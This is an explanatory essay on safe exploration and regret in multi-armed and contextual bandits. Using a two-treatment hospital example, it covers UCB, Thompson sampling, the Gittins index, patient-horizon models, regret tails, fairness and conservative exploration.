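# Safe exploration and regret when learning agents make costly mistakes

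## What is regret, and what does it leave out?

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when the errors hurt someone. It comes up wherever an agent (a team running a drug trial, a dosing program, a tutoring system) must try options it knows little about to find out which work. Statisticians have studied it for decades, as have computer scientists in reinforcement learning, where software learns from the results of its own actions. Most of this work measures performance by a single quantity, regret, which is the reward lost during learning compared with a stated standard, usually the best available way of acting.

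Suppose a hospital has two treatments for the same illness and expects 1,000 patients, who will arrive one at a time. Treatment A works for 60% of patients and B for 70%, but the doctors don't know these figures. If they did, they would give everyone B and expect 700 successes. Instead, they have to try each treatment on some patients and observe the results. Exploration is choosing an action partly to learn what it does, and exploitation is choosing the action that looks best on present evidence. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, call the two aims learning and earning. They point out that these aims conflict because a trial must put some patients on every treatment, including the worse ones, to identify the best.

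Exploitation alone can go badly wrong. Suppose the first two patients get A and both recover. A now looks excellent, while the untried B has only a default estimate of 50%. As more patients get A, its estimate settles near 60%, which is still above 50%, so B may well never be tried. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) simulated this problem ten thousand times with three options that succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The purely exploiting rule sometimes stuck with an inferior option for all 1,000 choices.

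### The model

The hospital faces a bandit problem: a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown average rewards, where the agent sees only the chosen option's result. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, and a gambler choosing which of several machines to play next, but the medical version is older than the name. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the subject to a 1933 paper by William Thompson on which treatment to give the next patient. In the simplest version, a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, and the success rates never change. This version also assumes that each result arrives before the next choice, which isn't true of a cancer trial in which survival takes years to observe.

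A bandit problem also assumes that treating one patient doesn't affect the next decision, which is often false. A morning dose of insulin, for example, changes what the patient's blood sugar will be when the evening dose is due. A Markov decision process (MDP) covers such cases because each action brings a reward and also changes the situation, or state, in which the agent makes its next choice. The contextual bandit falls between the two. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an MDP that lasts a single step. The agent sees the patient's age or heart rate before it chooses, but its choice has no effect on the next patient.

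A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can be as simple as "always give B", or it can use the whole record of past patients. The horizon is the number of decisions, patients or students over which results count, here 1,000. Some methods also need a prior, which is a probability distribution describing what the doctors believe about the unknowns (here the two success rates) before any data come in. The posterior is that distribution after the data have revised it.

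### Counting the loss

Write Δ for the gap between an arm's success rate and the best arm's, and N(T) for the number of patients out of the first T who get that arm. Cumulative regret is then

R(T) = T × (best success rate) − (expected number of successes) = Σ Δ · E[N(T)]

where the sum runs over the arms and E means the average over chance. Only A has a gap, of 0.1, so the hospital's regret is a tenth of the number of patients who get A. Giving everyone A loses 100 successes. Splitting the patients equally loses 50.

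The formula uses true success rates, which the hospital doesn't know, so it can't calculate its regret from its own records. Luck also affects the results. Even if all 1,000 patients got B, the number of successes would often differ from 700 by 15 or so. Regret is mostly used in proofs, and in simulations where the experimenter has set the rates.

A trial may also matter mainly because many thousands of later patients will get whichever treatment it favoured. The relevant measure is then simple regret, the gap between the best arm and the arm the learner finally recommends, which ignores losses along the way. The equal split does very well on this measure, because with 500 patients on each treatment, the chance that A, the worse treatment, comes out ahead is under 1 in 2,000.

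*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) calls another design Explore-first. Here it would give A to 100 patients and B to another 100, then give the remaining 800 whichever did better. The test phase loses 10 successes. With about 7% probability, A looks better by luck, and the other 800 patients then lose 80 more. Cumulative regret averages about 15.5, less than a third of the equal split's 50, but that 7% chance of recommending the wrong treatment compares with 1 in 2,000 for the equal split. Which design is better depends on how many patients come later, and cumulative regret over the first 1,000 does not include them.

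Bayesian regret is cumulative regret averaged over a prior. If every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely for each treatment, the average gap between two treatments is one third, so the equal split has a Bayesian regret of about 167. Its regret was 50 when the rates were 60% and 70%. Russo and colleagues report both kinds of result, because a simulation with one fixed set of rates doesn't show how much the result depends on those rates. A rule with low Bayesian regret can still do badly on a pair of rates that the prior makes rare, and a real trial may have those rates.

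### Two rules for the next patient

A confidence bound is the highest or lowest value of an unknown that the data still make plausible. An upper-confidence-bound rule gives each patient the treatment whose success rate has the highest upper bound. *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) credits the idea to a 1985 paper by Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins. In UCB1, the simplest modern version, the upper bound is the observed success rate plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of patients so far and n is the number who got that treatment.

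Suppose that after 200 patients in the trial, B has been unlucky. A has had 78 successes in 120 patients (65%), and B has had 48 in 80 (60%). One round of UCB1 goes as follows.

1. Work out the bonuses. For A it is √(2 ln 200 / 120), or 0.297. For B, with fewer patients, it is √(2 ln 200 / 80), or 0.364.
2. Add them to the observed rates. A's upper bound is 0.947 and B's is 0.964.
3. Give patient 201 the treatment with the higher bound, B.
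4. Record the result and recalculate both bounds.

So the hospital gives the patient B, although B looks worse, because it knows less about B. If B is good, the patient benefits. If it isn't, the failures lower B's bound. Two in a row would bring it to 0.945, just under A's, and patient 203 would get A. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner lists the worlds that fit the data, picks the most favourable one, and does what would be best there.

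Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, quote a guarantee that UCB1's expected regret after t patients is at most 8 ln t / Δ plus a small constant, summed over the inferior arms. For the hospital, this bound is about 553 lost successes, although the most it could lose is 100. The theorem is correct and describes how regret grows in the very long run, but it gives no useful limit for a trial of this size. In their simulations, cruder methods beat UCB1 in most settings. One of these was ε-greedy, which takes the best-looking arm most of the time and a random one otherwise.

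Thompson sampling, from the 1933 paper, chooses each option with a probability equal to the posterior probability that it is the best. When outcomes are successes or failures, the arithmetic is easy if the prior is a Beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α/(α+β), and it narrows as α+β grows. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every rate is equally likely. Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β, which gives the posterior. With a flat prior and the same 200 patients, a round runs like this.

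1. Write down the posteriors: Beta(79, 43) for A, with mean 0.648, and Beta(49, 33) for B, with mean 0.598.
2. Draw one success rate at random from each curve, say 0.62 for A and 0.65 for B.
3. Give the patient the treatment with the higher draw, in this case B.
4. Update B's curve to Beta(50, 33) after a success or Beta(49, 34) after a failure. A's curve stays as it was.

B's draw will be higher slightly less than a quarter of the time, which is also the probability that B is the better treatment, given the data and the flat prior. On the same data, UCB1 always chooses B. Thompson sampling's advantage over random exploration appears when there are more options. Russo and colleagues work through a case in which one option has 600 successes in 1,000 tries, a second has 400 in 1,000, and a third, almost untested, has 2 in 5. Random exploration wastes half its tests on the second option, which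 is almost certainly worse than the first. Thompson sampling selects the three with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a guarantee that, whatever the success rates, expected regret with K arms grows no faster than √(KT ln T).

### The Lai–Robbins bound

Lai and Robbins also asked how low regret can go. Their answer uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one observation supplies, on average, for telling two distributions apart. For an arm with success rate p and a rival hypothesis that the rate is q, it is

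kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For p = 0.6 and q = 0.7 this gives 0.0226, a small number, because a single patient says little about whether a treatment works 60% or 70% of the time. The theorem, in the form Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi give for success-or-failure arms, is that as T grows, regret is eventually at least about

Σ (Δ / kl) × ln T

For the hospital, (0.1 / 0.0226) × ln 1000, where ln 1000 is about 6.9, gives about 31 lost successes, compared with 50 under the equal split. This means about 306 patients get A.

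The reasoning behind it compares two worlds. In the real one, A works 60% of the time. In the other, A works slightly more than 70% of the time and is the better treatment. Only the results of patients who get A differ between the worlds, so a learner that tries A too rarely can't tell which world it is in. It will then neglect A in the other world too, where every patient who doesn't get A adds to the regret, up to the horizon T. To keep that regret low, the chance of the mistake has to shrink roughly like 1/T, which takes about ln T of accumulated evidence. Each patient who gets A supplies 0.0226 of it.

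But Explore-first lost only 15.5 successes, half the supposed minimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only over long horizons and to "consistent" learners, meaning those whose use of inferior arms grows more slowly than any power of T whatever the success rates are. Explore-first with a fixed test of 200 is not consistent, because its 7% chance of choosing wrongly doesn't shrink as the number of patients grows. With a million patients it would lose about 6,900 successes on average, where the Lai–Robbins formula gives 61. The policy "always give B" has no regret at this hospital but would be a disaster at one where A is better. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, say the consistency condition is meant to rule out such over-specialised rules.

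Prior knowledge also changes the bound. *Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) reviews results for learners who know the best arm's average reward in advance, but not which arm it is. These learners' regret can stay below a fixed limit however long the horizon.

Garivier and colleagues also show how far off the long run can be. They prove that regret at first grows almost linearly, while the learner can't yet tell the arms apart, and enters the logarithmic phase that the theorem describes only after a transition. Many applications never reach that phase. In a simulation with six arms whose success rates ran from 0.5% to 5%, Thompson sampling's regret stayed well below the "lower bound" at every horizon they could plausibly run. The 31 is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale. Another lower bound holds at every horizon T that is at least K. For any learner,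 some set of reward distributions leads to regret of at least √(KT)/20, but for two treatments and 1,000 patients that is barely more than two lost successes.

### What the total leaves out

Regret adds up everyone's losses, so it doesn't measure when those losses occur. Under Explore-first, the 200 test patients have an average recovery chance of 65%, and the 800 who follow have about 69.3%. The test patients are a fifth of the total but bear nearly two thirds of the loss. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* calls the method's performance during the test phase "terrible". A rule that spread the same 15.5 lost successes evenly over all 1,000 patients would have the same regret.

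Total regret also doesn't show who bears the losses. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) gives an example that is easy to put in medical terms. Younger patients can take a shared drug or one that works 60% of the time. Older patients can take the shared drug or one that works 70% of the time. The shared drug works half the time, but somebody has to test it to find that out. Each test loses an expected 0.1 of a success if the patient is younger and 0.2 if the patient is older. The plan with the lowest total regret therefore has younger patients do all the testing, although they have worse prospects to begin with, and older patients benefit from the results. Baek and Farias prove that under broad conditions every policy with the lowest possible long-run regret behaves this way, including a standard upper-confidence-bound rule. Sharing the burden may add little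 regret. Using real data on warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies up to tenfold between patients, they evened out the benefits across race and age groups with a small increase in the total.

Another repair changes the average. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) proposes Nash regret, which replaces the ordinary mean of patients' expected rewards with the geometric mean (multiply T numbers together and take the T-th root). One patient with almost no chance of recovery lowers the geometric mean sharply. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) describes the case Nash regret is meant for, in which a policy gives nearly everything to one of two people and can still have close to optimal ordinary regret. Nash regret would change very little for the hospital, where explore-first's loss per thousand patients would go from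 15.5 to about 15.7, because nobody's chance of recovery is near zero.

*Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Nash regret, as usually defined, averages each patient's prospects over all the ways the trial might have gone before comparing patients, but a population of patients lives through only one sequence of treatments. For example, the later 800 patients under Explore-first have a 69.3% chance on average across runs, but none of them has that chance in any actual run. In 93% of runs they all get B and have a 70% chance, and in the other 7% they all get A and have a 60% chance.

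The same is true of the average regret of 15.5, which never occurs because the hospital loses either 10 successes or 90. More sophisticated rules have a version of this problem, and Fan and Glynn proved that any rule tuned to meet the Lai–Robbins bound must have it. For many kinds of continuous reward, such as a blood-pressure reading, the probability of losing more than x falls only about as fast as 1/x, so a loss twice as large is about half as likely. Success-or-failure rewards still produce a heavy tail, but the probability falls somewhat faster. For success rates of 60% and 70%, the exponent in Fan and Glynn's formula is 1.31, so a loss twice as large is about 40% as likely.

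Very high regret usually results from bad luck with the better treatment, B, early on. If B fails in its first several patients, the rule mostly stops using it and so collects little data that could correct the low estimate. Overrating A is much less dangerous, because the rule keeps giving A and the results soon bring the estimate down. More exploration makes very high regret less likely but raises average regret. Panda and Agrawal (2026) extend the analysis to much broader classes of reward in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. They call expected regret a coarse summary that can miss, for example, a trial that exposes many patients to the worse treatment.

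Regret also leaves out how severe each mistake within a run was. Ten lost recoveries may mean that a hundred patients each had their chance of recovery lowered by ten percentage points, or that ten patients who would certainly have recovered didn't. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) raise this problem in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, using the example of drug treatment, where they want to distinguish rare severe complications from frequent minor side effects. They note that a learner with an optimal regret guarantee may still give the worst possible treatment to infinitely many patients, provided the cases grow rare enough. Their alternative, Uniform-PAC, limits the number of patients whose treatment falls short of the best by more than a given amount, for every amount at once and with high probability. It implies a good regret bound, but the reverse does not hold.

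All of these measures are calculated from the recorded reward. Suppose B also causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and A never does. Giving B to all 1,000 patients has zero regret and causes about 20 bleeds. When Kuleshov and Precup replayed a trial of opioid-addiction treatments with bandit rules, they had to count adverse effects and dropouts separately from treatment successes. A designer can subtract a penalty from the reward for each bleed, which requires deciding how many recoveries would offset one bleed, or can impose a safety constraint, which limits harm separately from the reward. Death is harder to account for in either way, because no later action can make up for it. Gazi and colleagues, who work on phone apps that send health prompts, also count burden and disengagement as harms. Someone who deletes the app after a run of badly timed messages sends back no more results,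 so any later harm from those messages is left out of the regret calculation.

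## How much exploration is worth its cost?

In a clinical trial, exploration harms the patients who get the worse treatment, while most of the benefit goes to people treated later. The right amount of exploration therefore depends on how many people will be treated later. A trial can help almost nobody if only ten more people will ever have the disease, but if 100,000 will, choosing the wrong treatment would do so much harm that a trial of several hundred patients is worthwhile.

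### The patient horizon

The statisticians Anscombe and Colton turned this argument into a calculation in 1963. In Colton's *A Model for Selecting One of Two Medical Treatments*, the patient horizon N is the number of patients who will need one of two treatments, A or B, before something newer replaces both. A trial takes n pairs of patients and gives A to one member of each pair and B to the other. The remaining N − 2n patients get whichever treatment did better. The model counts only the loss to patients who get the worse treatment.

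The expected loss depends on the gap δ between the two success rates and the sum s² of the two outcome variances. A success-or-failure outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p), so the hospital's rates of 60% and 70% give s² = 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45.

1. In the trial, n patients get the worse treatment and lose δ each, which comes to nδ.
2. The observed gap varies around δ with a standard deviation of s/√n. The worse treatment comes out ahead with a probability of about Φ(−δ√n/s), where Φ is the normal distribution function.
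3. When that happens, the N − 2n later patients also lose δ each.

Expected loss = nδ + (N − 2n) δ Φ(−δ√n/s)

For 1,000 patients, a trial of about 100 pairs, the size of the Explore-first trial described earlier, loses the fewest successes. A trial of 50 pairs would lose about 18 successes, and one of 200 pairs about 21.

| Patient horizon N | Best number of pairs | Share of patients in the trial | Expected successes lost |
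|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 100 | 20% | 15 |
| 10,000 | about 260 | 5% | 34 |
| 100,000 | about 450 | 0.9% | 53 |

The best trial size grows slowly with the number of people who need treatment, because each added pair cuts the chance of a wrong choice by a roughly constant proportion. But keeping to 100 pairs when 100,000 people need treatment would be a bad mistake. The expected loss would be about 689 successes, nearly all of it because there is a 6.8% chance that the remaining 99,800 people would get the worse treatment.

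Colton suggested estimating N from the number of new cases a year and the time before another treatment is ready for testing. The exact value hardly matters for a common disease, because N is so large, but it matters a great deal for a rare childhood cancer. *N-of-1 Trials in Pediatric Oncology* describes a "trial benefit paradox" in such cases. If a trial enrols every patient who will ever have the disease, half of them get the worse treatment, which is what would have happened if doctors had guessed.

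The calculation gives equal weight to a patient in the trial and a patient ten years later. Jobjörnsson and Christensen (2017), in *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited*, report that critics have often found this kind of model's treatment of ethics inadequate. Later statisticians added an explicit ethical penalty, or required the trial to stop before a fixed fraction of the N patients had entered it. *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* measures benefit separately for patients in the trial and patients after it, so a designer can weight the two groups differently. In the model's defence, if no evidence favours either treatment at the start, patients assigned to either one with equal probability have the same prospects as if their doctor had guessed. This defence weakens as results begin to favour one treatment.

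### When nobody knows the gap

The best n in the table assumes a gap of ten percentage points, but a hospital that knew the gap and which treatment was better would not need a trial. If the real rates are 60% and 62% and there are 100,000 patients, the best trial has about 4,900 pairs and loses about 136 successes. The 450-pair trial would lose about 540, because it picks the worse treatment 27% of the time. A trial can also be too large. If the rates are 60% and 90% and the horizon is 1,000 patients, about 22 pairs are enough and lose about 9 successes, while 100 pairs lose 30.

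One of Colton's two answers is that the trial should never include more than a third of the N patients, whatever the gap between the treatments. This limit comes from the case of a tiny gap, where a trial of n pairs of patients raises the chance of a correct choice above one half by an amount proportional to √n. The remaining N − 2n patients benefit, so the total gain is proportional to (N − 2n)√n. This is largest at n = N/6, which puts a third of all patients in the trial. *Evaluating Personalized (N-of-1) Trials in Rare Diseases* reaches a similar limit for a single patient who alternates between treatments and then stays on the better one, with the alternating phase taking up less than about a third of the total time. In that setting, the patient who bears the burden of exploration also gets the benefit.

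His other answer puts a prior on the gap. If the gap has a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation σ₀, and each outcome has variance σ², the best share of patients to put on each treatment is

p* = 1 / (3 + √(9 + 4R)), where R = Nσ₀² / 2σ²

If σ₀ is ten percentage points and σ² is 0.225, the average for the hospital's two treatments, the formula gives about 78 pairs for 1,000 patients and about 1,030 pairs for 100,000. For 100,000 patients, a hospital that is unsure of the gap should therefore run a trial more than twice as large as one that knew the gap was ten points, because the prior includes small gaps, which take many patients to detect and still matter when so many people are affected. Under this prior, n grows like the square root of N, whereas with a known gap it grows like the logarithm.

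In Anscombe's version, the doctors look at the results after every pair and stop when one treatment is far enough ahead, so they don't fix n in advance. For the hospital with 1,000 patients, a simple rule is to stop when either treatment leads by eight successes. On average this takes about 75 pairs and loses about 10 successes, compared with 15 for the best fixed trial, and it picks the worse treatment 2.8% of the time. The rule also adjusts to the gap between the treatments. If B worked for 90% of patients, it would stop after about 27 pairs and lose 8 successes, while the fixed trial of 100 pairs would lose 30. The optimal rule requires a smaller lead towards the end because fewer patients remain to benefit from further testing.

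Jobjörnsson and Christensen also drop an assumption that rarely holds, that everyone with the disease either takes part in the trial or waits for it to end. In practice, most patients get the current standard treatment while the trial runs. If the new drug is better, a long trial therefore delays access to it for patients outside the trial too. As a result, the amount of evidence needed to stop the trial depends on whether the new drug looks better or worse than the standard treatment.

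### The Gittins index

A fixed horizon of 1,000 patients counts patient 1,000 in full and patient 1,001 not at all. Discounting avoids this abrupt cutoff by replacing the horizon with a discount factor, d, which makes each patient count slightly less than the one before. If d is 0.99, the hundredth patient after the current one has a weight of about 0.37, and all future patients together count about as much as 100 present ones.

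For this version of the bandit problem there is an exact optimal answer, which Gittins and Jones published in 1974. It gives each treatment a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends only on that treatment's own record:

G = max over stopping rules τ of E[discounted successes before τ] / E[discounted patients before τ]

A stopping rule here is any plan for when to drop the treatment based on its results. The index is thus the best discounted success rate the doctors could expect if they started this treatment now and were free to drop it later. That freedom makes an untested treatment valuable, since the doctors can drop it after a few patients if it is bad and keep it if it is good. The theorem is that giving each patient the treatment with the highest index maximises expected discounted successes.

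Villar and colleagues list index values for d = 0.99 and a flat prior. To see how the rule behaves, suppose A has had five successes and two failures, and nobody has tried B.

1. A's estimated success rate is 0.67 and its index is 0.82. B's estimate is only 0.50, but its index is 0.87, so the next patient gets B.
2. If B fails, its index drops to 0.70 and the following patient gets A.
3. If B succeeds, its index rises to 0.91 and the following patient also gets B. A failure at that point would bring it down to 0.78, and the doctors would return to A.

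The theorem also makes the calculation practical. By Villar and colleagues' formula, solving the whole problem at once for three treatments and 100 patients takes about 1.1 billion steps. Calculating the index takes 4,851 steps regardless of the number of treatments, because it handles each treatment separately.

*Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials* (Smith and Villar, 2017) applies the Gittins index to measurements such as blood pressure instead of successes and failures. A treatment's index is then its average result so far plus a learning bonus. The bonus grows with the discount factor, because doctors have longer to use what they learn, and shrinks quickly as they collect data on the treatment.

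The proof assumes that a treatment's record changes only when someone receives it, so results for one drug can't change the estimate for a similar one. It also assumes that discounting is geometric and continues forever, that the prior is correct, and that each result arrives before the next patient does. Smith and Villar add that the choice of treatment is almost fully predictable from past results, so a doctor who knows what comes next could hold back certain patients and bias the comparison. The designs also have low statistical power. When Smith and Villar wrote in 2017, nobody had used the index in a real trial. They thought it was best suited to rare diseases, because patients arrive slowly and those in the trial are a large share of everyone who has the disease.

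The optimal rule can also permanently abandon the better treatment. If B is better but does badly early on, and A's index stays above B's, no one gets B again and its index never recovers. This is still optimal under discounting, because the expected gain from another test of B is smaller than the expected harm to the patients being treated now. But discounting gives less weight to future patients, and people who will need treatment in twenty years might object to that.

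### Rare runs with very large losses

The patient-horizon formula and the Gittins index both optimise an average over all possible runs, so neither gives extra weight to rare, very large losses. Fan and Glynn trace those losses to a difference in how much bad luck each type of mistake requires. For a rule tuned to the Lai–Robbins bound to keep overrating A over T patients, A must keep producing unusually good results in a number of patients proportional to T, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with T. Underrating B takes far less bad luck. Once B looks inferior, the rule tries it only about ln T times, so about ln T unlucky results are enough to keep it out of use. The chance of k unlucky results in a row falls exponentially with k, so when k is a multiple of ln T, the chance is a power of 1/T. For most continuous rewards the power is one, which gives the 1/x tail described earlier.

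In most runs, regret stays near a modest multiple of ln T, so someone watching a few runs would see nothing wrong. Fan and Glynn conclude that minimising expected regret makes the tail of the regret distribution about as heavy as it can be while average regret still grows logarithmically. With a 1/x tail, average squared regret, which gives large losses more weight, grows roughly in proportion to T or faster. Panda and Agrawal have since found the exact tail for one such rule when rewards take a limited set of values, such as symptom scores from 0 to 10.

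Wrong assumptions make the tail heavier still. If a rule assumes normally distributed outcomes and the true variance is twice the assumed one, the chance of losing more than x falls only like 1/√x, and even the average regret grows about as fast as √T. Dependence between results has a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider a best arm that succeeds 80% of the time and another that succeeds 70% of the time. When results are independent, the tail exponent is 1.34. When the best arm succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success but only 50% after a failure, its overall rate is still 80%, but the exponent falls to 0.58. When the exponent is below one, average regret grows as a power of T. A clinic could see such streaks if outcomes depended on which staff were on duty that week.

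Their remedy is to widen the confidence bounds so that the rule explores 1 + b times as much. This multiplies both the tail exponent and long-run average regret by 1 + b. With b = 1, the hospital's exponent would rise from 1.31 to 2.62, so a loss twice as large would be about 16% as likely instead of 40%. The extra exploration also protects against a true variance up to twice the assumed one.

Whether this protection is worthwhile again depends on the horizon. For 100,000 patients, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 51 lost successes, and doubling that to 102 is a small loss when a run that settles on A could lose thousands. For 1,000 patients, doubling raises the loss from 31 to 61, which is more than the 50 successes lost by splitting patients equally throughout. These formulas describe very long runs and are unreliable at 1,000 patients, but they suggest that this kind of protection suits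 large populations better than small ones.

### Counting the worst outcomes

A designer who cares about bad runs can account for them directly in the objective. Fan and Glynn list three common choices. A mean–variance objective subtracts a penalty for variability. Value-at-risk is a threshold that losses exceed only with a chosen small probability, such as 10%. Conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%.

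The choice of risk measure matters for the hospital's 100-pair trial, which loses 90 successes in 6.8% of runs and 10 in the rest. Its value-at-risk at 10% is only 10, because the large loss happens in fewer than one run in ten and so doesn't affect it. The average loss over the worst tenth of runs is about 64. Minimizing that average would take about 230 pairs, which would lower it to 29 but raise the average loss over all runs from 15 to 24.

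Much of the research on risk-averse bandits applies these measures to the outcomes of each arm instead. The best treatment is then, for example, the one whose worst tenth of outcomes has the highest average. This objective could favour a drug with a slightly lower average benefit but fewer severe reactions. It protects individual patients from a dangerous drug, but it does not by itself protect the whole population from a run in which the doctors settle on the wrong one. It also tends to need more exploration, because only about a tenth of each treatment's results directly inform the quantity the doctors are estimating.

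### When patients differ enough

All of this assumes that someone has to get a treatment that looks worse so that others can learn from it. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this is sometimes unnecessary. They study a contextual bandit in which a patient's expected benefit from each treatment is a weighted sum of the patient's features, such as age and kidney function. The doctors have to learn the weights. Under the greedy rule, they always give each patient the treatment with the higher predicted benefit for that patient.

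Greedy learning fails in the plain two-treatment problem because the doctors stop using a treatment that does badly by chance. When patients vary, B may still look better for some of them even if the doctors underrate it, and those patients' results correct the estimate. The doctors can then explore while giving every patient the treatment that looks best for them.

The theorem requires a condition called covariate diversity. Write X for a patient's features as a list of numbers, and u for any direction in the space of features. The condition is that, for every u,

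the smallest eigenvalue of E[XXᵀ · 1{X·u ≥ 0}] is at least λ₀, for some λ₀ > 0

Here 1{…} is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Any pair of estimates divides patients along a line (or its equivalent with more features) into those for whom A looks better and those for whom B does. The eigenvalue measures how much the patients on one side vary in the direction where they vary least. If it is above zero for every pair of estimates, each treatment keeps going to patients who vary enough to improve the estimates of all its weights. With two treatments and some standard technical conditions, the greedy rule's regret then grows only like ln T, the best possible rate.

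This condition is hard to meet in medicine. It implies that each treatment is the better one for some patients, which rules out a drug that is worse for everyone. It also rules out an intercept, a base level of benefit that a treatment gives to all patients. With an intercept, bad early luck can make a treatment look worse for every possible patient, and then nobody gets it. The guarantee also doesn't extend to three or more treatments. In those cases the greedy rule still succeeds with some probability, which is higher when outcomes are less noisy and when each treatment is given to more patients at the start.

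Bastani and colleagues propose a safeguard called Greedy-First, which follows the greedy rule while checking whether the patients given each treatment are varied enough for that treatment's weights to converge. If they aren't, it switches to a method that explores deliberately. In simulations with two treatments and 10,000 decisions, the greedy rule had the lowest regret when patients were diverse. When the simulation included an intercept, the greedy rule did very badly on average, although most runs did not need deliberate exploration. Greedy-First switched in only 69 of 1,000 runs when tested alongside methods with a correct prior, and in 139 under a harder set-up. It had the lowest regret in both cases.

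Greedy learning also does well in tests on recorded data more often than the theory would suggest. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford on 524 public datasets, in which the greedy rule beat a wide range of bandit methods on more than 400. In Bastani and colleagues' own tests on four health datasets, the greedy rule did as well as any other method with brain recordings and eye movements, but with recordings of fetal heart rate it got stuck on a poor policy.

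In the fourth dataset, each patient was given a low, medium or high dose of warfarin, with a reward of 1 for the correct dose and 0 otherwise. The greedy rule had the lowest regret of all the methods, though it never gave anyone the high dose. Few patients needed that dose, so with the number of patients available, never giving it led to less regret than exploring to learn who needed it. Greedy-First began to explore because the high dose was getting too little data, and it had higher regret than the greedy rule. Bastani and colleagues expect that Greedy-First would have overtaken the greedy rule with more patients. They add that the greedy rule would do poorly if a wrong dose did more harm to patients who needed the high dose than to others, a difference the reward doesn't reflect.

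## Can an agent learn without doing much worse than current practice?

A hospital testing a new treatment usually already has a standard one. This known, acceptable way of acting is called the baseline policy. Conservative exploration lets an agent try alternatives as long as its results never fall far below what the baseline would have produced.

### The exploration budget

The usual form of the condition comes from Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*. Write μ₀ for the baseline's average reward, μ(s) for the true average reward of whatever patient s gets, and α for the fraction of the baseline's reward that the hospital is willing to give up. Then for every t up to the horizon,

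μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) μ₀ t

The left side minus the right side is the exploration budget, which must never go below zero. The true averages of the new treatments are unknown, so the algorithm, Conservative UCB, uses confidence bounds instead. It handles each patient as follows.

1. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound for every treatment.
2. Propose the treatment with the highest upper bound, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would.
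3. Work out what the budget would be after giving it, valuing every trial of a new treatment, past or present, at that treatment's current lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, give the proposed treatment. Otherwise give the baseline.

Suppose long records show that a hospital's standard treatment, A, works for 60% of patients. Treatment B is new, and α is 0.05, so the hospital must keep its average success rate at 0.57 or higher. Each patient who gets A adds 0.03 to the budget. Nobody has tried B, so its lower bound is zero and one trial could use up 0.57 of the budget. The hospital must therefore give A to 19 patients before it can give B to the 20th.

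Later trials put less at risk because the evidence raises B's lower bound. The table assumes that B works for 70% of patients, that its observed success rate stays at 70%, and that the hospital uses 95% bounds of the kind Wu and colleagues propose, adapted to success-or-failure results.

| Patients given B so far | Lower bound for B | Further patients on A needed for the next trial |
|---|---|---|
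| 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.32 | about 3 |
| 100 | 0.41 | about 1 |
| 190 | 0.48 | none |

Revaluing old trials in step 3 greatly reduces the number of patients on A needed to offset them. If each of the first 50 trials counted as a loss of 0.57 successes, the total would be 28.5, which would take 950 patients on A to offset. With the lower bound at 0.32, the same 50 trials count as a loss of only 12.7 successes, which 423 patients on A offset.

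### The price of a small α

In this run, about 586 of the 1,000 patients get A before the budget stops limiting the use of B, so the hospital loses about 59 successes, more than the 50 it would lose by splitting patients equally. An ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule that knew A's success rate would have given everyone B here, so the whole loss comes from caution. With α at 10%, the loss falls to about 22. With α at 1%, the hospital must give A to 99 patients for each one who gets B, so only ten patients get B and the hospital loses 99 of the 100 successes it could lose.

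Wu and colleagues prove that with K new treatments and n patients, regret is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ₀)

where L grows roughly like the logarithm of n. The first term is the usual regret of an unconstrained rule, and the second is the price of the constraint. Because the price is added on, it matters less and less as n grows. A cruder plan, which gives everyone the baseline until the savings cover the worst that an ordinary rule could lose, instead multiplies the regret guarantee by about 1/(αμ₀), or 33 for the hospital.

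They also prove that, when rewards are normally distributed with variance 1, any algorithm that meets the constraint has regret of at least the larger of K/(51.5 αμ₀) and √(Kn)/7.2 for some set of average rewards. With the hospital's figures, this lower bound is only about four successes, so it is of little use for a trial of this size. But it does show that, in the worst case, no algorithm that meets the constraint can avoid extra regret that doubles when α is halved. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, extend the method to decisions that depend on each patient's features, and prove that the extra regret from caution then stays below a fixed limit however long the horizon.

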